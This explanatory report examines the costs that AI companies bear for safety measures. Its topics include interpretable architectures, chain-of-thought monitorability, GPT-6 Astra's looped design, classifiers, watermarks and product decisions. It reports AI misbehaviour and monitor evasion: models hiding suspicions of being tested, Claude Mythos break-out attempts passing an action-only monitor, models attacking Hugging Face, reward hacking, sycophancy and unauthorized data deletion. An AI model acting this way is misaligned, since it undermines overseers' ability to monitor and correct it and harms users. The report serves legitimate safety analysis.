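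Even the interpretable GPT-3-level model that the researchers hope for would take a lot of computation to train. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If a sparse model of equal ability still needed at least 100 times as many at that size, training it would take at least 3 × 10²⁵, more than outside researchers estimate was used to train GPT-4.

People also have to interpret the circuits. The team spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be too large for people to understand without automated help.

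Work from 2026 has not removed these obstacles. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes weight-sparse training as much more expensive than ordinary training and hard to extend beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. By comparison, GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Much also remains unexplained in the small models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, explanations of single weights held up on new text for only 10% to 15% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, though the figure for an ordinary model was about 1%.

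Another kind of sparsity may give up less capability. The models in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limit how many neurons can be active at once in part of each layer, but not the number of connections. Making the layers moderately wider made up for the loss in performance. These are also research models and not yet products a company could sell, but the result is a reason to try the method at larger sizes.

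Gao and colleagues also suggest using sparse models to inspect ordinary ones. In an early test, they trained a sparse model to match an existing ordinary one, with a translator between the two at each layer. Changing a readable part of the sparse model then produced a matching change in the ordinary one. For a leading model, the sparse model would cover only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception. Used this way, it would help a company inspect its main product without taking sales from it.

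### A model that works through named concepts

Guide Labs, a much smaller company than OpenAI, has built a language model that gives up far less capability. The model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team first labelled more than a trillion words and word fragments of training text with some 33,000 concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine or state elections. Just before Steerling predicts a word, an extra layer rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of three parts: the named concepts, other concepts the model learned by itself, and a remainder. The last step only adds these up, so engineers can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a word's chances. They cannot calculate in the same way how the network underneath arrived at those concepts.

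The team measured the loss of capability by training models with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold. The models with the layer predicted text slightly worse at every amount of computing, and the gap did not grow with size. The layer makes up 4% of Steerling's weights, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would make up under 1% in a model as large as the leading ones. If the pattern continues at that size, a large company could adopt this design with little loss of capability.

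Comparisons with other companies' models are less informative about how much capability the design gives up. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary on the company's website, reports that Steerling averages 51.6 on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size average between 48.2 and 67.3, but their makers used 2 to 16 times as much computing, which could explain much of the gap. Steerling also had extra training on code and mathematics, which probably inflates its average. Without the two mathematics tests, its average is lower than those of all six models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scores 46%, compared with 65% for Meta's Llama 3.

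Steerling did poorly in an outside test of whether its concepts help people correct it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave it 400 short patient cases, and it recognized 51 of the 144 that were dangerous. For the cases that doctors had written, the researchers then adjusted the 20 concepts most closely linked to each kind of danger. This led Steerling to recognize 17 of the 85 dangerous cases it had missed, but also to miss 25 of the 47 it had recognized. Adjusting randomly chosen concepts worked about as well.

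The same team found that a great deal of information could be read from the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model with no special design. They trained a probe, a simple formula applied to that activity, to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. Given one of each, the probe would rank the dangerous case higher about 98% of the time, but Qwen's own answers identified only 65 of the 144 dangerous cases. The best method for correcting Qwen fixed only about a quarter of its misses.

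Basu and colleagues tested one medical task on an early release of Steerling, so their result does not settle how useful the design is. It does suggest that Steerling, which gives up little capability, is not fully interpretable, and Guide Labs itself describes it as "not a fully transparent model". A hospital that wanted to know which concepts influenced an answer might find Steerling worth paying for, but one that wanted to fix wrong answers would not yet get much from it.

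### Paying for readable reasoning

Companies that rely on reading a model's chain of thought face a different trade-off, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, using about a hundred times as much computing power for the initial training of the largest as for the smallest. It then trained them all further on the same mathematics, science and coding problems, and ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort, with more effort meaning a longer chain of thought. It measured capability by the average success rate on three sets of hard problems.

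OpenAI measured monitorability by having a language model, the monitor, judge whether the model being tested had, for example, cheated or relied on a hint. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), the score is how often the monitor detects the behaviour when it happens, multiplied by how often it correctly reports that nothing happened. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest answers scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest answers.

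OpenAI then compared models of equal capability. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and the smaller one is generally easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger model does more computation per word, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

The smaller model uses more computing in total because it has to write so much more. A company could get slightly better answers by using that computing to let the large model reason for longer. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the large model solves 60% of problems when it reasons briefly. With twice the computing it might solve 66%, while the small model solves 64% with the same amount. By choosing the small model, the company would pay for the extra computing and give up 2 percentage points of capability to get reasoning that is easier to monitor. OpenAI describes the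 real loss of capability as small.

The experiment has several limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The capability tests resembled the problems the models had trained on, so the tax could differ on other work. OpenAI also ignored waiting time, although customers would have to wait longer for a longer chain of thought. And the exchange works only where the large model would otherwise run at low effort. On the hardest tasks, a company would run its largest model at full effort, and there may be no smaller model that can match it.

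Some ways of keeping reasoning readable require smaller sacrifices. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about what it had just done, and reading the reasoning behind its replies, made the model easier to monitor. A company would need to do this only when it wanted a closer look. The training method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* helped with ordinary models as well as those whose reasoning had become less informative.

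A model can also remain monitorable after a major change of architecture. DiffusionGemma is a version of Google's Gemma that drafts a block of text at once, while most models write one word at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model is about as monitorable as ordinary Gemma, even though it writes less reasoning. This may be partly because it still produces the blocks in order, so later reasoning builds on text that a monitor can read.

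### Checks added to an existing model

A company can also leave its model unchanged and check what goes in and out. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, screen conversations with Claude for dangerous requests, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic reported that the early 2025 version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

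In January 2026 Anthropic reported a new version of this safety check that adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model. A probe reads Claude's internal activity, which the model produces anyway, and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. The new version refused about one request in 2,000. If a company spends $100 million on running its models, the first version would add almost $24 million and the new version about $1 million. Once a company has decided to run a safety check, it has an ordinary commercial reason to make the check cheaper.

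Probes can also make a product better. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score on a task. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, says the probes are efficient enough to run in real time. A customer who pays for an agent to repair software doesn't want one that passes the tests by tampering with them, so an AI company could sell this check as a feature.

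Explaining a model's internal activity in sentences takes far more computing than running a probe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that does this with two further models, which start as copies of the one under study. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Each description requires running another model of the same size, so companies will probably save such tools for conversations that already look suspicious.

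### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had moved away from its former main aim of fully understanding how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team has turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining models completely has proved difficult, while translating their internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its products, though the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

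Lindsey also gives reasons for urgency. Claude models have attacked real computer systems, and investigators need to know why. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

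Anthropic's team was studying finished models and had no complete explanation to withhold, so the company did not shelve a safer design here. But the researchers are now concentrating on tools that a company can add to the models it already sells without threatening its sales. Commercial interest and the team's safety reasons both favour that choice, so the decision alone cannot show how much each mattered. Guide Labs, which has no leading model to protect, is investing in a new design. Theory would predict this of a newcomer, but it is only one case.

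### Which designs a company would adopt anyway

Companies need little outside pressure to adopt safety measures that customers like, as with InstructGPT. Longer reasoning is another example, since it helps models solve harder problems and OpenAI found that it also tends to make them easier to monitor. Classifiers appeal less to customers, but a company can justify spending 1% of running costs on them to protect itself against scandals and lawsuits.

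Pressure from rivals matters more for designs that give up a moderate amount of capability, such as a smaller model that reasons for longer. In Polborn's example of a market with very demanding buyers, a firm whose product is 2% weaker than its only rival's would keep 45% of sales. A company might accept that loss for a bank that needs to monitor its AI closely, but it would hesitate to switch every customer to the safer design. Slower answers and higher computing bills would add to the loss.

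A system that answers questions but cannot act could be just as capable in conversation and cheaper to run, since it would not spend hours on a task. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a system of this general kind, called Scientist AI. But customers would have to carry out the work themselves, and a company that expects to earn most of its money from agents would lose revenue.

The table runs roughly from the lowest tax to the highest.

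| Design | Extra computing | Capability given up | What users notice | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback (InstructGPT) | Some extra training | None on average, judging by users' preferences | More helpful answers | Improves the product |
| Classifiers with a probe (Anthropic, 2026) | About 1% | Help with blocked topics | A refusal in about 1 in 2,000 requests | Nearly free |
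| Follow-up questions to the model | Only when used | None | Little, unless the answer has to wait | Nearly free if used selectively |
| Concept layer (Steerling) | Small; the layer is 4% of the weights | Slightly worse prediction of text | Answers they can trace to concepts | Promising, but untested in a leading model |
| Smaller model that reasons for longer | More, because it writes more | Small, except on the hardest tasks | Slower answers | Affordable for some customers |
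| System that answers but does not act | None, and often less | Completing tasks on its own | They do the work themselves | Uncompetitive with agents |
| Weight-sparse model | 100 to 1,000 times as much | Almost everything beyond simple code, so far | Far higher prices | Uncompetitive |

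## OpenAI's choice of a less readable design for GPT-6 Astra

Companies give up little today by keeping a model's reasoning readable, but they can lose that readability by changing how they build their next model. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They advised developers of leading models to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. They also asked developers to report such effects, as Constantin noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

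On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, and said it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days earlier, a news outlet had reported that OpenAI built Astra with recurrent depth, which lets a model reason more before it writes anything.

### How recurrent depth works

A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, sends its internal state through some of its layers more than once for each word. Raschka, who writes books on how language models work, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model released in July 2026. It turns the text into numbers, passes them through 22 blocks of layers, and then passes the result through the same 22 blocks again before choosing a word. The model therefore gets 44 rounds of processing but stores weights for only 22 blocks.

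A looped model of this kind needs about as much computing per word as an ordinary model with 44 different blocks, but it is roughly half the size, so it needs less memory to run. In experiments that Raschka describes, looping barely changed how many facts a model could store, but it improved the model's answers to multi-step mathematics problems.

Estimates of how much computing looped models save vary widely. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. Raschka reports on SMELT, a September 2026 study in which looped models needed about 6.8% to 18% less computing in training to predict text as well as ordinary ones. SMELT is the better guide to what a company gains because it compared models with about the same total size and the same computing per word, though its largest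 models had only 54 billion weights.

Looping affects monitoring because it increases a model's depth, the number of computation steps it can do in a row before it must write something. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. A model that can do 50 steps per word has to write at least 20 words to solve it. A model that can do 100 might need only 10, which gives a monitor half as much to read.

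A looped model can still write out a chain of thought, and at a modest depth it has to do so for hard problems. But a company can easily add more loops, which could reduce that need. Raschka describes a 2025 research model with eight blocks, in which the operator chooses how many times the middle four repeat. With 8 loops, the state passes through 36 blocks, and with 64 loops it passes through 260. The model's score on a test of common sense mostly stopped improving after about 8 loops, but mathematics and coding benefited from more. AI companies earn a lot from coding, so they would have a reason to add more loops. However, Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass helped only slightly and made training slower and less stable.

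### The report and the reply

The Information, a technology news outlet, published its report on September 1, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning that a model does in its internal activity, in a form people cannot read. The Information wrote that the loss of visible reasoning was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were concerned about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

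Safety researchers reacted with alarm. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI models, acting on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might copy and extend the technique.

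Pachocki replied about four hours after the report appeared. He said the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", which the company released in 2023. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture.

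This reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had said the report was very bad if true, but he called the smaller increase in depth "great news". He still urged companies to go no further until they had better ways of aligning and understanding their models. Others thought that no company should weaken monitorability even slightly to improve performance.

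Pachocki's figure also does not show how much depth OpenAI added in the latest generation, because he compared Astra with GPT-4 rather than GPT-5.6 Sol. Hashim noted that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Raschka thought it highly likely that Astra has loops, but pointed out that an ordinary model with twice as many blocks would fit the same description.

### What OpenAI found in Astra

When OpenAI released the model, it published its safety tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". As in OpenAI's earlier tests, a second model acted as the monitor.

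Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter than Sol's, sometimes nearly empty, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When both models wrote at length, the difference mostly disappeared, but Astra remained harder to read on a few tests. A monitor that saw both actions and reasoning, as OpenAI's own monitoring system does, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, although a monitor that saw only actions did better.

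Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models rules for their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model with this much control might be able to leave out what a monitor looks for. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so when a task requires long written reasoning, a monitor should still be able to see that reasoning.

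The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested how much Astra can do without writing any reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. When OpenAI released Astra, the institute warned that its estimate might be too high, because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI does not plan to sell Astra with its written reasoning switched off.

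### OpenAI's case for releasing it

OpenAI argued that Astra was safe to release because it behaved better than Sol, even though it was harder to monitor. In a simulation, the company had both models redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 of Sol's. On tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was also significantly less likely to make unauthorized transactions or lose data, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

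These results are encouraging, but Astra's reduced monitorability makes them harder to interpret. A model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison after excluding tasks in which either model had mentioned this, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this check depends on the models writing down their suspicions, and Astra writes down less. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, makes a similar objection to several of OpenAI's alignment results.

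OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. It said this took significant computing power, which suggests that it still cares about monitoring. It promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It did not define the limit, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell how close the next model comes to it.

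### Architecture or greater capability

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater capability. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 paper, who was by then working at OpenAI, said the decline came from a jump in intelligence, not from changes in architecture or from training that directly rewarded or punished what Astra wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI said in the system card that it was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it was still looking for the cause.

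OpenAI published more evidence on November 10 in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Models that predict ordinary text better after their initial training can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture also make this possible. Later training by trial and error can increase a model's control over its reasoning, and so can training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

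If that is right, monitorability would decline even without loops. Better text prediction is the basic goal of initial training, so a company cannot simply give it up. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and adds that changes like looping can strengthen the effect.

Raschka also doubts that loops are to blame. More capable models have long needed less written reasoning, because they make fewer mistakes and go back over their work less often. Luna, a smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family, uses about 80% more words than Sol to reach similar performance, and few people consider Sol dangerously unreadable because it uses fewer words.

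*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability cannot fully explain the drop, which was much larger than the trend in earlier models would predict. On that trend, a model as capable as Astra should have managed problems of about 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, far below UK AISI's estimates. OpenAI had also reported in March that further training made models worse at controlling their reasoning, but Astra's control improved during that stage. OpenAI probably changed something in the training, though not necessarily the architecture.

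Greater capability therefore probably explains much of the decline, and the loops explain a smaller part. Doubling the depth seems too small a change to account for a jump from 6 minutes to 40, though minutes of human work do not convert directly into steps of computation. The cleanest test, which only OpenAI could run for a model like Astra, would be to train two versions that differ only in whether they have loops and compare them at equal capability.

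The two explanations also overlap, because companies use loops to make a model more capable, and part of that capability is doing more without writing. However much each explanation contributes, OpenAI reportedly chose a technique that tends to make models harder to monitor, at a time when its chief scientist believed monitorability was already declining.

### What is happening at other companies

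Anthropic's models raise similar concerns. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic's Mythos models usually have more control over what they write in their reasoning than its Opus models do. Before Astra, Claude models had much more of this control than OpenAI's models did, perhaps because Anthropic had accidentally trained on the reasoning. A company can therefore make its models harder to monitor without choosing a less readable architecture.

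On December 2, UK AISI published a broader assessment, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). It found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One test used a monitor that could see only a model's actions. In the weakest of several simulated secure environments, 45% of the break-out attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, 凤凰网 reports. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs. Still, the result suggests that monitoring actions alone may not make up for losing readable reasoning.

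OpenAI cannot stop recurrent depth from spreading by using it sparingly, since the basic idea dates from 2018. The Chinese company ByteDance has released Ouro, a small looped model that runs its 48 blocks four times. Google has experimented with a different architecture in DiffusionGemma, which was about as monitorable as its ordinary counterpart. In May 2026, before the argument over Astra, the experts UK AISI consulted for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether designs that reason internally would become dominant.

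Draganover writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. This could improve safety if they find something better, such as reliable ways to read a model's internal activity. But a company that no longer depends on readable reasoning has less reason to make sacrifices for it.

### Why this is mostly business stealing

OpenAI had little reason to worry that a more readable Astra would cannibalize its products. It built Astra to replace its earlier models, and a version without loops would have replaced them too. The risk was that a slightly weaker or more expensive Astra would lose customers to Claude or Gemini. Kahn reports that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models, so cheaper processing was valuable. A newcomer building a leading model would have had the same reason to use loops.

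The SMELT figures give a rough idea of how much more computing companies would need if they avoided looped models. If a looped model needs 6.8% to 18% less computing in training, an ordinary one needs about 7% to 22% more to match it. That is a moderate safety tax, similar to that of the early version of Anthropic's classifiers, although the classifiers added to the computing needed to run the model, not to train it. If the savings were 50% to 90%, as in the studies that Kahn cites, the ordinary model would need 2 to 10 times as much computing, and few companies would accept that voluntarily.

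Kahn mentions that OpenAI may also have wanted to hide its model's reasoning from competitors, who can train their own models on the written reasoning of a better one. But OpenAI already hides most of its models' reasoning from customers, as Raschka points out, so loops would add little protection.

The case does not meet the test for suppression, because there is no evidence that OpenAI shelved a more readable model that was as good as Astra. Sol was easier to monitor but much less capable. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 99.9%. Raschka thinks better training and data account for most of Astra's success. If so, OpenAI may have gained little from the loops.

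OpenAI also has a commercial reason to preserve some monitorability, because it has used written reasoning to catch misbehaviour during training and customers will not want agents that nobody can check. But much of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as the next company that a runaway agent might attack, so competing firms are likely to preserve less monitorability than the public would want.

Pachocki's fear of a race fits well with the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a company that holds back can persuade its rivals to do the same only if they can see that it is holding back and trust it to continue. Outsiders cannot check how many loops Astra has, which is one reason several people in the dispute called for independent audits. Korbak and his colleague Jasmine Wang wanted the leading companies to commit jointly to avoiding unreadable designs.

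Cannibalization could become a problem later. Alex Mallen, another researcher who commented on the report, warned that returning to readable reasoning would be very costly for companies once their models had moved away from it. By then, a readable model might well be weaker than the product that brings in most of a company's revenue.

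## Product decisions and promises by AI companies

Nobody has published an estimate of how many customers OpenAI would have lost with a more readable but slightly weaker GPT-6 Astra. There is better evidence about some of OpenAI's earlier decisions, because the company had asked users what they would do or measured how often they came back.

### A watermark for ChatGPT

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. When several words would fit about equally well, the software uses a secret rule to favour some of them. A detector that uses the same rule can check whether a passage contains more of the favoured words than chance would explain. A teacher could use such a detector to spot an essay that ChatGPT wrote.

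The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had working prototypes of a watermark for ChatGPT by about 2022 but did not release them. Internal documents described the watermark as "99.9% effective", according to Search Engine Journal. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, quotes the newspaper's account of two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of the ChatGPT users surveyed expected such technology to cause false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

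In public, OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). People could remove the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. The watermark might stigmatize non-native speakers who use AI to help them write in English. Even a low error rate would produce many false alarms across a huge volume of text.

The survey result reflects business stealing, since users objected to a watermark that only ChatGPT would have. Total use would probably have fallen by less than 30%, because people often don't follow through when they say they will use a product less, and few would have stopped entirely. If the 30% of users who said they would use ChatGPT less had cut their use by a fifth, total use would have fallen by 6%. A newcomer that added a watermark would have faced the same problem, so the case does not meet the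 test for suppression.

In August 2026 the European Union began requiring AI companies to mark generated text so that software can recognize it. Companies that don't comply can face fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales, or about $1.5 billion a year at OpenAI's current rate. Anthropic responded by watermarking Claude's text worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026). OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark ChatGPT's text only in the EU. Business customers elsewhere can switch the watermark on. OpenAI said it wanted "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026).

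OpenAI's test results support its technical objections. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, it found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of passages twice as long. After someone changed a quarter of the words, it found the watermark in only 17%. At that 1% error rate, a school that checked 1,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 10 students. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that Claude's watermark can also appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread.

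But the same weaknesses exist in Europe, where OpenAI is now introducing a watermark "to comply with the EU AI Act". OpenAI changed its decision because of a law that also applied to its rivals. Anthropic's choice suggests that a company can use a watermark worldwide without serious harm to its business, at least if it sells mostly to other businesses. ChatGPT has more students among its users, and they have more reason to avoid detection.

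### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI was choosing between several versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that test users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise people. Holding it back would have been safer, but OpenAI released it on April 25.

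After an update to ChatGPT, users immediately complained that it was flattering them absurdly. One user jokingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal and was told the idea had potential. Within two days, OpenAI decided to withdraw the update.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), part of the cause was that the company had begun rewarding the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to reward agreement. OpenAI launched HH because test users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It says its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the tone team had set up a channel to discuss it. In both accounts, some staff had doubts, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user figures.

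OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems such as excessive flattery, even when user tests look good. However, it went back to a version from March that chief executive Sam Altman said was also too flattering. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Customers got OpenAI to withdraw the most embarrassing behaviour in a few days because everyone could see it. They were much less able to notice harm to a small number of vulnerable people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. We can't tell from that count how many crises a less flattering model would have prevented, but OpenAI could not have detected any of these crises from a rise in daily use.

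### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and it was less flattering and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o at the same time, but users protested, and within days Altman said paying customers could keep it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said some subscribers needed time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

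The safer model also seems to have held back growth. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new version was not connecting with users and that competition had never been stronger. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality and made its next models warmer.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. OpenAI had kept GPT-5 as the default for everyone else, so it did adopt the safer model. But it also kept selling the less safe one to the people most attached to it, who may have been at higher risk than most. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who are already unwell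 may use it more.

### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google faced a different choice because its new product was less reliable than its old one. By 2020, its researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer were working on a chatbot, later named LaMDA, that they believed would change how people search the internet. They repeatedly asked Google to release it to the public. Executives refused, at least once saying that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (Fox Business, 2023, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal).

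Google's leaders have said the company held back its chatbot because of quality. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in 2026 that the internal version was "a lot more toxic" than the one Google let people try in 2022, PPC Land reports. Co-founder Sergey Brin said Google was too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. Brin was admitting to a mistake, which makes the explanation more credible. The fear was also reasonable, since both Google's and Microsoft's chatbots made factual errors in their first public previews.

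The evidence that Google was protecting its revenue comes mainly from current and former employees, who told The Wall Street Journal that executives worried about harm to Google's reputation and to its search advertising. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Fortune (2023) reports that when Google was preparing its own chatbot, Bard, the product's leader told staff that "Bard is not Search". He said chatbots were not good at getting facts right, but the distinction also kept Bard separate from Google's most profitable product.

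These motives are hard to separate. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, cited "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. That phrase covers both motives. Search earns money because people trust it, so a chatbot that invented facts under Google's name could damage the same business that a good chatbot might replace.

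The timing counts against safety as the only explanation for when Google decided to offer a chatbot. Google announced Bard about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA, the model behind Bard, had improved over the years, but probably not enough in those ten weeks to explain the decision, and competition lowered the standard a chatbot had to meet.

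If Google was protecting search, the replacement effect made it more cautious. An incumbent's reluctance to undercut itself can delay a dangerous product as easily as a safe one. Google's search revenue was still growing in mid-2026, so the feared loss has not happened so far.

### Character.AI and its youngest users

De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters. The service became popular with teenagers. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company over his long conversations with one of its characters, and other families later sued too.

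In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 within a month. Teenagers could still make videos and follow stories with set choices. The company said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, and its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected to lose some of them. The company probably lost a smaller share of its revenue than of its users, because teenagers are less likely to pay for subscriptions.

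Character.AI said regulators and reporters had raised questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers, even when filters work perfectly. It was also facing lawsuits, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a proposed federal ban on AI companions for minors. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with several of the families who had sued. The company made a real sacrifice, but its decision is better evidence that outside pressure works than that companies will restrict a popular product on their own.

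### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It chose not to put the model on general sale, and it offered the organizations up to $100 million in free use.

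By restricting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up sales of its best model to everyone else. The model was expensive to run, and once the free credits ran out, Anthropic charged five times as much for it as for its flagship model at the time. If Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many more customers, it gave up fewer sales than it seemed to. It also gained publicity and goodwill from some of the largest buyers of AI.

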